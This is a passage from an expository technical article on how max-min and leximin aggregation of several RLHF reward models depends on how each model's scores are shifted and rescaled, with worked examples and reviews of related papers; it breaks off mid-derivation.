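# How max-min and leximin reward aggregation depends on normalization

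## Reward models, groups and the worst-off rule

Max-min and leximin are two rules for training one AI system when several scores of its answers conflict. Max-min raises whichever score is lowest. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the second-lowest score, then the third, and so on. For language models, the scores usually come from reward models, which are learned functions that score how well a response to a prompt fits someone's preferences or meets one objective, such as helpfulness. Both rules have to compare scores from different reward models to find the lowest. Developers often shift or rescale the scores first, which is called normalization, and the choice of normalization can change which system training produces.

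### Training a policy on human comparisons

Most reward models for language come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the process in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they have people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and they fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they sample new responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this procedure, used about 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third. Leading models now go through many more rounds, and RLHF is one of several training stages.

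Researchers call the language model in the last step a policy, because for each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible response.

The comparisons themselves contain no scores, only choices. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depend on the difference between their scores:

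P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data. The formula uses only score differences, so the comparisons cannot determine the offset, a constant added to all of the model's scores.

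In the third step developers do not simply maximize the score. A reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases it without limit drifts towards responses that score well and serve people badly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the responses y that the policy π gives to prompts x. In the second, π_ref is a reference model, normally the one that the first step produced. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it: take the policy's own responses, ask how many times likelier the policy makes each one than the reference model does, and average the logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when the two agree. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. (Papers differ on the symbol. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social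 Choice Perspectives*, multiply the penalty by 1/β, so that a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

### Why there are several reward models and one policy

When a single reward model is fitted to everyone's preferences, the fitting step settles disagreements among annotators by a rule that the developers may never have examined. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single model fitted to pooled data aims at the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose that 80% of the data come from people who prefer A to B nine times in ten, and 20% from people who prefer B to A nine times in ten. The pooled probability for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which corresponds to a reward about one point higher for A than for B. Training then pushes the policy towards A for everyone.

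Halpern and colleagues identify the rule more exactly. Given unlimited comparisons and a separate free parameter for each response's score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Few developers would say they had chosen Borda's voting method, which dates from the eighteenth century and has known merits and faults.

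Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect on a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes, fitted one reward model to the mixture, and checked how often it predicted each group's choices. With equal numbers, accuracy was 67% for the first group and 70% for the second. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the first and fell to 42%, below chance, for the second. The groups were designed to differ, so the gap would probably be smaller with real annotators, but the averaging argument predicts a gap in the same direction.

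The obvious solution is to fit a separate reward model to each group, meaning a set of people whose preferences one reward model represents. Developers may know the groups in advance, for example from demographic data, or may have to find them. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) clustered annotators with similar preferences, fitted a reward model to each cluster, and reported better win rates for the separate models.

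Several reward models can also arise when everybody agrees. Developers want a model to be both helpful and safe, and these goals conflict often enough that *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) is entirely about the trade-off between them. For example, a detailed answer to a question about drug doses might score high on helpfulness and low on safety.

A developer can avoid the conflict between groups by training a separate policy for each, and some researchers do. This doesn't work for objectives, since the same answer has to be both helpful and safe. It often doesn't work for groups either, because a company releases one model to the public or doesn't know which group a user belongs to. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that once group-level estimates have to be combined for a single deployed model, someone has to choose the aggregation rule.

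### The sum, max-min and leximin rules

Let r₁, …, rₙ be the reward models, and let Vᵢ(π) be the average score that rᵢ gives to the responses of policy π. The sum rule, which economists call utilitarian, picks the policy with the highest total V₁(π) + … + Vₙ(π). The max-min rule, also called egalitarian, picks the policy whose lowest score, minᵢ Vᵢ(π), is highest.

*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of leximin. Leximin sorts each policy's scores from lowest to highest, so (1, 4, 7, 1) becomes (1, 1, 4, 7). It then compares two policies' sorted lists place by place, and the policy with the higher score at the first place where they differ wins. If the lists are identical, the policies tie.

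Here are three policies and the average scores that three reward models give them.

| Policy | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 3 |

The sum rule picks A by a wide margin. Max-min rejects A because of the 1 in the third column, and it leaves B and C tied at 3. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest scores, 3 for B and 4 for C, and picks C, which has the smallest total of the three policies.

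The tie between B and C points to a defect in plain max-min. If C had also scored 6 from the third reward model, it would have matched B on two scores and beaten it on the other, but max-min would still have ranked them equally. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) lists Pareto optimality among the axioms that max-min violates. This axiom requires that a policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody rank strictly higher. Leximin satisfies it because raising any one score while holding the others fixed always improves the sorted list.

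The table includes only A, B and C, but in real training a developer can also blend them, because a policy is a distribution over responses. A policy that answers as A does 30% of the time and as B does the other 70% scores 4.8, 4.5 and 4.5. Its lowest score is higher than the lowest score of A, B or C. Max-min and leximin often select such a mixture. Under the sum rule, mixing never helps, because some single option always reaches the highest total, as Hartman and colleagues prove.

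Researchers have trained policies under all of these objectives. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues (2024) learned a separate reward for each party from recorded comparisons, then optimized one policy under utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare. Nash welfare is the product of the parties' scores. MaxMin-RLHF, the best-known method that uses the worst-off rule, maximizes the lowest average score minus a single KL penalty.

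### The case for the worst-off, and its price

Halpern and colleagues compare two responses. One is worth 2 to every annotator, and the other is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the other half. The totals are the same, so the sum rule ranks the responses equally. Many people think there is a reason to prefer the first, and max-min ranks it higher because its lowest value is 2 rather than 1. The case for max-min is stronger when the worst-off people are in need. Mandal and Gan cite vaccine distribution, in which the vulnerable should come first, and programmes for maternal and child health. In political philosophy, John Rawls made the best-known argument for focusing on the worst-off position. He asked what arrangement people would choose if they did not know which position would be theirs. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational chooser with an equal chance of every position would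 maximize the average instead, and the dispute remains unresolved.

The usual objection to max-min is that it gives no weight to any group above the worst-off. Suppose there are a hundred groups and two policies. Under the first, ninety-nine groups score 10 and one scores 1. Under the second, every group scores 1.01. Max-min ranks the second policy higher, even though it lowers ninety-nine groups' scores by almost nine points each to raise one group's score by a hundredth of a point. Leximin gives the same ranking, because it compares the other scores only to break ties. The sum rule has the opposite problem, since it would take ten points from one group to give 0.11 to each of the other ninety-nine.

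Some rules fall between the sum and max-min. Generalized Gini welfare, which Mandal and Gan analyse, sorts the scores and takes a weighted total with the largest weight on the lowest. Putting all the weight on the lowest score gives max-min. Another rule maximizes the product of scores. Mandal and Gan prove that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy with the highest product guarantees each of n parties at least 1/n of what the max-min policy would give it. This guarantee weakens quickly as n grows, and with ten groups it covers only a tenth of each group's max-min reward.

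This argument assumes that a 3 from one reward model and a 4 from another are on the same scale. Losing nine points on one model to gain a hundredth of a point on another seems like a bad trade only if a point is worth the same on both.

### Shifting and stretching one model's scores

A positive affine transformation replaces every score r with a·r + b, where the scale a is greater than zero and the offset b can be any number. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one example, with a = 1.8 and b = 32. Applied to a single reward model with no KL penalty, such a transformation never changes the best policy, because each policy's average score goes from V(π) to a·V(π) + b, which keeps the policies in the same order. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) states this result for reinforcement learning generally. In the table, halving the first reward model's scores and adding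 10 turns 9, 3 and 3 into 14.5, 11.5 and 11.5, and A still scores highest.

The KL penalty complicates this slightly. For one prompt, the objective is the sum over responses of π(y)·r(y) − β·π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), with the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation. Setting the derivative for each response to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives

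r(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β). Now put a·r + b in place of r. The offset contributes the same factor, e^(b/β), to every response, and it cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. The scale does not cancel. It turns r/β into a·r/β, exactly as if the developer had divided β by a.

Suppose the reference model gives the better of two responses a probability of 10%, that response's reward is two points higher, and β is 1. The best policy gives it a probability of about 45%. Doubling the reward scale raises this to 86%, as does halving β with the scores unchanged. A developer with one reward model can therefore undo any change of scale by resetting β, and can ignore the offset.

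With several reward models, that freedom becomes a problem. Each column of the table could undergo its own positive affine transformation without changing how that reward model ranks the three policies. But max-min compares scores across columns, so these transformations can change which policy it chooses. It rejected A because the third model's score of 1 was lower than the first model's 9 and the second model's 8. Theoretical work on these rules usually makes the columns comparable by assumption. Mandal and Gan assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and Hartman and colleagues assume that some outcome is worth exactly zero to everyone. Fitting separate reward models to separate sets of comparisons does not ensure that their zeros line up or that a point from one is worth a point from another.

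## Why learned rewards have no fixed zero or unit

The free offset in a Bradley–Terry reward model can differ between prompts. Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so a model can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt and still fit their choices equally well.

### A separate constant for every prompt

Let C(x) be any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the response, and define a second reward model r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

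r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + C(x) − r(x, B) − C(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Each recorded choice has the same probability under both models, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. Someone could add 50 to every score for cooking questions and subtract 50 from every score for tax questions without changing any prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on the trained policy, rather than treat its raw score as an absolute utility.

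Knowing a group's ideal policy would not determine the constants either. If we solve the formula for the best policy π* under a KL penalty to get the reward, we find r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + C(x), where C(x) can again be any function of x. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for step-by-step reasoning, where the free term depends on the text so far and can affect the scores of intermediate steps.

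A trained network still produces some particular C(x). Lambert describes the usual construction, in which developers add a small linear layer that turns a language model's final hidden state into one number. That state encodes the prompt as well as the response, so the prompt can raise or lower the score. The size of this effect depends partly on the random starting weights and the course of training, and the comparisons do not correct it.

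Averaging over prompts reduces all these constants to one. If V(π) is the average score of policy π under the original model, its average under the shifted model is

V′(π) = V(π) + E[C(x)]

The last term is the same for every policy, since a policy affects the responses and not the prompts. Like any other constant offset, it doesn't change how a single reward model ranks policies. With two reward models, it can determine which score is lower. Suppose a policy averages 2.0 under the first group's reward model and 2.5 under the second's, so the first group looks worse off. Adding 1 to the first model's scores raises its average to 3.0, and now the second group looks worse off, although nobody's preferences have changed.

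Comparing responses to different prompts would remove some of this freedom, because C(x) would have to be the same for all prompts if enough comparisons linked them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) found no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt. Even with comparisons across prompts, each group's reward model would still have its own free constant, because no annotator's choice links one group's scores to another's.

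### How choice noise sets the unit

Unlike the zero, the unit of a Bradley–Terry score has a definition. If a share P of choices go to response A over response B, solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the score difference d gives

d = ln(P / (1 − P))

The difference between two responses' learned rewards is the log-odds of the choice between them. If 60% of a group's choices on a pair go to the same response, the difference is about 0.4. At 75% it is 1.1, at 88% it is 2.0, and at 99% it is 4.6.

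Learned rewards measure how consistently people choose, which can differ a lot from how much the choice matters to them. The Bradley–Terry model follows from assuming that each response has an underlying value u, that each judgement adds random noise, and that people pick the response with the higher noisy value. If the size of the noise is b, the probability of choosing A is σ((u(A) − u(B)) / b). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the usual formula is the special case b = 1. In general, as Sun and colleagues note, the noise can be absorbed into the values, so that a fitted score is u/b.

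Suppose A is better than B by 4 units of value for each of two groups. In the first group the noise is 2, so the score difference is 4/2 = 2.0 and 88% choose A. In the second the noise is 10, so the difference is 4/10 = 0.4 and 60% choose A. The second group might be patients comparing two answers about drug interactions. They have a great deal at stake, but their reward model would still have compressed scores because they can't easily tell which answer is right.

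Disagreement within a group has the same effect. In one derivation by Sun and colleagues, each annotator chooses deterministically, and all the noise comes from differences between annotators. A 60% share for A could mean that everybody is nearly indifferent, or that six people in ten strongly prefer A and four in ten strongly prefer B. The fitted difference is about 0.4 in both cases. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) also criticize the Bradley–Terry model because it can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores.

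This compression is probably common. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) cites studies in which two annotators agreed on only 60–75% of pairs. If all pairs were equally contentious, about 72–85% of choices would go to the more popular response, and score differences would be only about 1.0 to 1.8. The size of the gaps also depends on the question annotators are asked. Quan had three annotators judge 200 pairs of texts, some for overall quality and some on narrower points such as readability and logic, and they agreed clearly more often on the narrower points. A reward model for readability would therefore tend to have wider gaps than one for overall quality, even if overall quality is what people care about.

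The scale of the scores also depends on training. Sun and colleagues point out that in a typical data set annotators compare each response only once. The single recorded choice for a pair is then unanimous, so the loss −log σ(d) keeps falling as the score difference d grows, without limit. The scores stop growing because of the network's limited flexibility, conflicting examples elsewhere in the data, and the developer's choices about when to stop training and how strongly to penalize large weights. Longer training therefore tends to stretch the scores, and stronger regularization tends to compress them.

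Model size can have a similar effect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters on the same comparisons of summaries. They then drew 64 summaries per prompt from a policy and scored them with each model. The highest-scoring summary beat an average one by 1.4 points under the smallest model and 2.2 points under the largest. Larger models were also more accurate, at 71% against 66% on held-out pairs. More accurate predictions can justify wider gaps, so part of the increase reflects better prediction of the same preferences.

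Accuracy tests can't detect a wrong unit, because doubling every score leaves every ranking unchanged. The relevant test is calibration, which checks whether responses that a model predicts will win 88% of the time do win that often. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where models pick the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a high leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee that a point has its textbook meaning.

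### The minimum over copies of one reward model

In 2023 two research teams trained several reward models for the same job, called an ensemble, and took the minimum of their scores. They did this to stop a policy from exploiting one model's mistakes, rather than for fairness. The minimum is high only if every model gives a high score.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a simulation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judgement and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five small reward models on identical data with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. Their worst-case optimization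 gave each response the lowest of its five scores:

R(x, y) = minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

They used this score for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses (up to 12,500) and returns the one with the highest score, and for 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Ensembles improved the final best-of-n result, as judged by the large model, by up to about 75% over the average single reward model with noisy labels, and by up to about 30% without noise. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores still let the policy exploit errors at high n, but the worst-case rule did not. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case rule prevented this exploitation with a KL weight of 0.01, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

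The advantage was smaller in prompt-by-prompt comparisons. With noisy labels, best-of-n responses chosen by worst-case reward beat those from single reward models 58.3% of the time, and responses chosen by the plain average beat them 57.8% of the time.

Coste and colleagues describe no shifting or rescaling of the scores before taking the minimum. The Bradley–Terry loss didn't guarantee that the five models would have similar constants, but they started from the same pretrained network and saw the same data, which probably kept them close. If one model had scored everything far below the others, the minimum would always have been that model's score, and the method would have done no better than a single reward model. They also reported that the five models' scores differed little from one another at the start of reinforcement learning when the labels were clean. The scores differed much more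 with noisy labels, but we can't tell from the paper's figures how much of that came from different constants.

Eisenstein and colleagues addressed the constants directly. They wrote that if different reward models settle on different values of C(x), then "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless". Their remedy was an extra term in training. As a loss to be minimized, it is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η·(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

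where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose, y⁻ is the rejected one, and η is a small positive number, 0.01 in their experiments. (The paper prints the extra term with a plus sign next to a log-likelihood, which one would maximize, so the sign makes sense only for a loss.)

Suppose the chosen response scores 7 and the rejected one 5. The extra term, 0.01 times the square of their sum, is 0.01 × 12² = 1.44, while the first term is only 0.13. Subtracting 6 from both scores gives 1 and −1, which reduces the extra term to zero but leaves the difference at 2 and the predicted probability at 88%. Training therefore moves the midpoint of each pair towards zero. The extra term does not fix the scale, because it depends only on the sum of the two scores.

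With that fix in place, the team compared the minimum with other ways of combining five reward models. On summaries, using the largest reward models and the best of 64 samples, the average of five models gave responses that beat the untuned policy's 90.0% of the time. The rate was 88.3% for the minimum and averaged 85.3% for single models. On a dialogue task, the corresponding figures were 81.6%, 79.2% and 77.9%. These numbers are for ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs, which did better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final training stage. The minimum slightly beat the average in some tests with small reward models, but the team judged it worse overall. These experiments don't show how much harm unaligned constants would have done, because every reward model fitted to comparisons used the extra term.

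No way of combining scores could correct a mistake that all five models shared. On the dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the human data were in list form, compared with about half of the policy's responses after reinforcement learning against the ensemble.

### Errors in one target and differences between targets

The minimum over an ensemble and the minimum over groups have the same formula but different meanings. The members of an ensemble are noisy estimates of a single function, so given unlimited data and perfect training, they would differ only by constants. Any gap that remains after the constants are aligned is error, and choosing the lowest score is a cautious response to it. The members also share a meaningful scale, because they all estimate the log-odds of the same annotators' choices. A developer only has to align the constants, and centring every model on the same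 pairs of responses does this reasonably well.

MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum over reward models for different groups. Even with perfect training, these models would differ, because the groups want different things and each model would keep its own additive constant and level of choice noise. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) observes that many preference-learning algorithms assume rewards are comparable across contexts, although in practice rewards can differ systematically in scale and variance.

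Centring doesn't give different groups a common zero. Suppose two groups judge the same pairs of responses, and the first finds nearly all of them useful while the second finds nearly all of them useless. The extra term moves both groups' midpoints to zero, so a policy that writes similar responses would look equally good for both. Zero means "about as good as what the annotators saw", and the groups disagree about how good that was. Quan's normalization, which shifts each reward model to a mean of zero after training, has the same limitation if a developer applies it across groups.

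### Attempts to anchor the scores

One way to get a real zero is to train the reward model on labels for individual responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, rather than on comparisons alone. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a model trained on such labels has no free constant. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) explains that developers don't do this everywhere because high-quality ratings take more labour and need precise instructions for the raters, which makes them scarcer than comparisons.

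An option that takes less work is to let annotators reject every response. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adapts a model of consumer choice by the economist Daniel McFadden, in which people can decline all the options. Rejection gets a score of zero for every prompt. Under the model's assumptions, a response that scores 0 is as likely to be chosen as rejected, and one that scores 2 is chosen over rejection 88% of the time. This fixes C(x) and makes zero mean "just acceptable". The unit still depends on the noise in annotators' choices, and a group with high standards will score the same response lower than a group with low ones.

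*RRC* (2026) replaces the rejection option with a small set of actual responses, called anchors. A generative reward model, which is a language model that judges which of two responses is better, compares each new response with the anchors. The more anchors a response is judged better than, the higher it scores. The anchors come from a fixed reference policy, because the quality of anchors from the policy in training would change as that policy improved.

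These methods do little to fix the unit. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates a separate scale for each prompt, in a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons without a reward model. The scale works like a temperature, widening or narrowing score differences according to how noisy the choices on that prompt seem to be. But the method limits each scale to between 0.5 and 2 and fixes their geometric mean at 1. It can therefore identify one prompt as noisier than another in the same data set, but if a developer fits each group separately, it can't identify one group as noisier than another.

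The most complete attempt to represent disagreement explicitly is by Fang and colleagues. Their reward model predicts both an average score r and a standard deviation s for each response, so disagreement doesn't have to shrink the gap between average scores. They prove that adding a constant to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same positive number, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry model has a fixed unit only because it fixes the noise in advance.

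Their solution uses two quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₁ the lower. Besides the comparisons, the training data record whether individual responses exceed each threshold. Let z₁ and z₂ be the z-values, from the normal distribution, that correspond to the probabilities of exceeding them. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response with an 84% chance of exceeding −1 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1 has z-values of about 1 and 0, so the only solution is r = 1 and s = 2. The method outperformed the baselines in simulations and on four real data sets with divided annotators.

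Under this method, two groups' reward models would share a zero and a unit only if passing each threshold meant the same thing for both groups. In the experiments, an outside reward model or a language-model judge supplied the labels, and the thresholds were percentiles of its scores. A developer who used one such judge for every group would get a common scale, but one set by the judge.

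## How offset and scale decide which model counts as worst-off

With two responses and two reward models, we can work out exactly how shifting or scaling one model's scores changes the policy that max-min picks.

### Two responses and two reward models

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The policy gives A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The first group prefers A, and its reward model, model 1, scores A at 1 and B at 0. The second group prefers B. Its reward model, model 2, would score A at 0 and B at 1, but its scores carry a scale a and an offset b, so it scores A at b and B at a + b. The policy's average scores are

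V₁ = p and V₂ = a(1 − p) + b

As p rises, V₁ rises and V₂ falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. Solving p = a(1 − p) + b gives

p = (a + b) / (1 + a)

If the formula gives more than 1, V₁ is below V₂ for every possible p, and max-min picks p = 1. If it gives less than 0, V₂ is always lower, and max-min picks p = 0.

| Scale a | Offset b | p under max-min | Lowest average score | p under the sum |
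|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | any |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | any |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | any |

Model 2 ranks B above A in every row, yet the max-min policy ranges from always giving A to always giving B. (Quantile scores, which depend only on how each model orders the responses, would give p = 0.5 in all five rows.)

The second row is odd if we interpret the scores using the Bradley–Terry model. A gap of 4 points means that the second group chooses B about 98% of the time, while a gap of 1 point means that the first group chooses A 73% of the time. Yet the nearly unanimous group gets its preferred response only one time in five, because its score for B is so high that a small share of B raises its average to match the other group's.

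Under the sum rule, the total is V₁ + V₂ = (1 − a)p + a + b. The offset b adds the same amount for every policy, so it can't affect the choice, but the scale a can. The rule picks B when a is above 1 and A when a is below 1, and every policy ties at a = 1. A larger scale therefore gives model 2 more influence under the sum and less under max-min.

Differences in scale have caused problems in practice for developers who add rewards together. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains a language model on two automatic rewards. One lies between 0 and 1, while the size of the other depends on the model's vocabulary. When the researchers combined the raw rewards and normalized only the total, the larger reward contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as the smaller one, and accuracy fell.

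Under max-min, the effect of scaling a model's scores depends on where zero is. Multiplying a positive score by 4 raises it, which makes that model less likely to be the lowest, but multiplying a negative score by 4 lowers it. If a developer subtracts 1 from both models' original scores and then multiplies model 2's scores by 4, each group's preferred response scores zero and the other scores below zero. The averages are then p − 1 and −4p, which are equal at p = 0.2. If the developer instead sets zero midway between each model's two scores before scaling, the averages are equal at p = 0.5. With the same preferences and the same scale of 4, the policy therefore gives A 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, depending on whether zero is set at each group's worse response, the midpoint, or its better response.

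Some researchers set the scale deliberately. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) describes an equalizer rule, under which an outcome with equal scores is the max-min solution if it lies on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no score can rise without another falling. Multiplying two scores V₁ and V₂ by positive constants α₁ and α₂ changes the equal-score condition from V₁ = V₂ to α₁V₁ = α₂V₂, so a developer can trace out the front by trying many pairs of constants. A developer who lets training set the scales also picks a point on the front, but doesn't know which one.

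Mandal and Gan propose an axiom that rules out this dependence. Roughly, it requires a fairness rule to rank two policies the same way in two situations if the ratio between each party's values for the policies is the same in both. Max-min violates this axiom. When a = 1 and b = 0, the average scores are (0.5, 0.5) at p = 0.5 and (0.8, 0.2) at p = 0.8, so max-min ranks p = 0.5 higher. When a = 4 and b = 0, they are (0.5, 2) and (0.8, 0.8), so max-min ranks p = 0.8 higher, although the ratio between model 2's scores is 2.5 both times. Nash welfare satisfies the axiom and picks p = 0.5 for every a when b = 0, but it still responds to offsets. When a = 1 and b = 1, the product of the scores is p(2 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Social choice theorists classify rules by which changes in scale and offset leave their rankings the same.

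### When one model is always the lowest

In permanent dominance, one reward model is lowest under every available policy, so it alone decides the outcome. This happens if the highest average score that any policy can reach under model 1 is no higher than the lowest average score that any policy can get under model 2. To see why, take any policy π. Then

V₁(π) ≤ max V₁ ≤ min V₂ ≤ V₂(π)

so the lower score is always V₁(π). The max-min objective with a KL penalty becomes V₁(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the ordinary RLHF objective for model 1. The two objectives agree at every policy, so they produce the same gradients and the same trained policy. With more than two models, the condition has to hold between model 1 and each of the others.

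In the two-response example, model 1 is permanently dominant when b is at least 1, and model 2 is permanently dominant when a + b is at most 0. In general, a model is permanently dominant if its best score is no higher than the other model's worst, but this condition is not always necessary. If both groups like the same responses, model 1 can be lowest under every policy even though its best score is well above model 2's worst.

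In each round, the training algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues estimates every group's average score and updates the policy using only the reward model with the lowest average. If the same group always had the lowest average, the other groups' reward models would never contribute to an update. The lowest average would still rise during training, so a developer tracking only that number would not notice the problem.

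Limiting how far the policy can move makes dominance easier to reach. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) represents the pull of a reference model as a cap on the policy's KL divergence from it. Suppose the reference model gives A half the time and the cap is 0.11. Then p must stay between about 0.27 and 0.73. Model 1's highest average is 0.73 and, with a = 1, model 2's lowest is 0.27 + b, so an offset of 0.46 is enough for permanent dominance, compared with 1 when the policy can move freely.

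Real policies choose among more than two responses, and their scores can move further, by up to about two points in the best-of-64 tests by Eisenstein and colleagues. As a rough guide, a difference of a few points between two reward models' constants could therefore be enough for one model to decide everything.

Model 1 can also determine the final policy without giving every policy its lowest score. Let π₁ be the policy that is best for model 1 alone, and suppose that V₁(π₁) ≤ V₂(π₁), so the lowest score under π₁ is V₁(π₁). Model 1 gives every other policy at most this score, so no policy has a higher lowest score, and π₁ is a max-min policy. (The same argument works if we subtract the KL penalty from every score.) Model 2 might be lowest for part of the training run, but training should still end at π₁. With two objectives, this happens when the line of equal scores misses the Pareto front.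 Park and colleagues found that no Pareto-optimal policy equalized the scores in their Four-Room test environment.

### The weights behind a max-min policy

The lowest number in a list is also the smallest weighted average of the list, since the smallest average puts all its weight on the lowest number. Max-min therefore has the form

max over π of [min over w of Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(π)]

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. This is a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the policy to raise the weighted score and the other chooses the weights to lower it. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of play doesn't matter in such games when the players can randomize, so the problem is equivalent to

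min over w of [max over π of Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(π)]

In this version, we find the best policy for each set of weights and then choose the weights for which the best total is smallest. Park and colleagues prove that the best total is a convex function of the weights, which makes these weights fairly easy to find. A max-min policy is therefore always optimal for some weighted sum of the reward models. The scores determine the weights, which the developer may never look at.

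To find the weights in the example, let w be the weight on model 1. The total is w·p + (1 − w)(a(1 − p) + b), and its highest value over p is

F(w) = max(w, a(1 − w)) + b(1 − w)

When w is above a/(1 + a), F(w) equals b + w(1 − b), which rises with w as long as b is below 1. When w is below a/(1 + a), F(w) equals (a + b)(1 − w), which falls with w as long as a + b is above 0. The minimum is therefore at

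w = a / (1 + a)

and F there is (a + b)/(1 + a), which is the lowest score we found directly.

With a = 4, model 1 has a weight of 0.8 and model 2 has 0.2. Model 2's scores are stretched four times as much as model 1's and weighted a quarter as much, so the weights exactly cancel the scale. The offset doesn't affect the weights while b is between −a and 1. At either limit, all the weight moves to one model.

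The policy depends on the scale even though the weights cancel it. At these weights, A and B have the same total score, so every p is optimal for the weighted sum. Only the requirement that V₁ equal V₂, which depends on a and b, determines p.

Park and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with three responses that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. With a weight of one half on each objective, the weighted sums are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. A policy that always gives the first response maximizes the weighted sum but scores 0 on the second objective. The max-min policy gives each of the first two responses half the time and averages 1.5 on both objectives. An algorithm that found the right weights and then trained on the weighted sum could therefore end up with a lowest score of 0, the worst possible.

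A KL penalty removes this ambiguity, because for any fixed weights only one policy is best:

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β)

This is the formula for a single reward model, applied to the weighted sum of scores. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) shows that the best policy for a weighted sum can be built from the best policies for the separate rewards. With a KL penalty, it is the weighted geometric mean of those policies, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1.

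We can't simply put the old weights into this formula. At w = a/(1 + a) the responses A and B have equal totals, so the formula returns the reference model unchanged. The penalty changes which weights solve the problem. Park and colleagues derive the version with a KL penalty, which for a single prompt means choosing the weights that minimize

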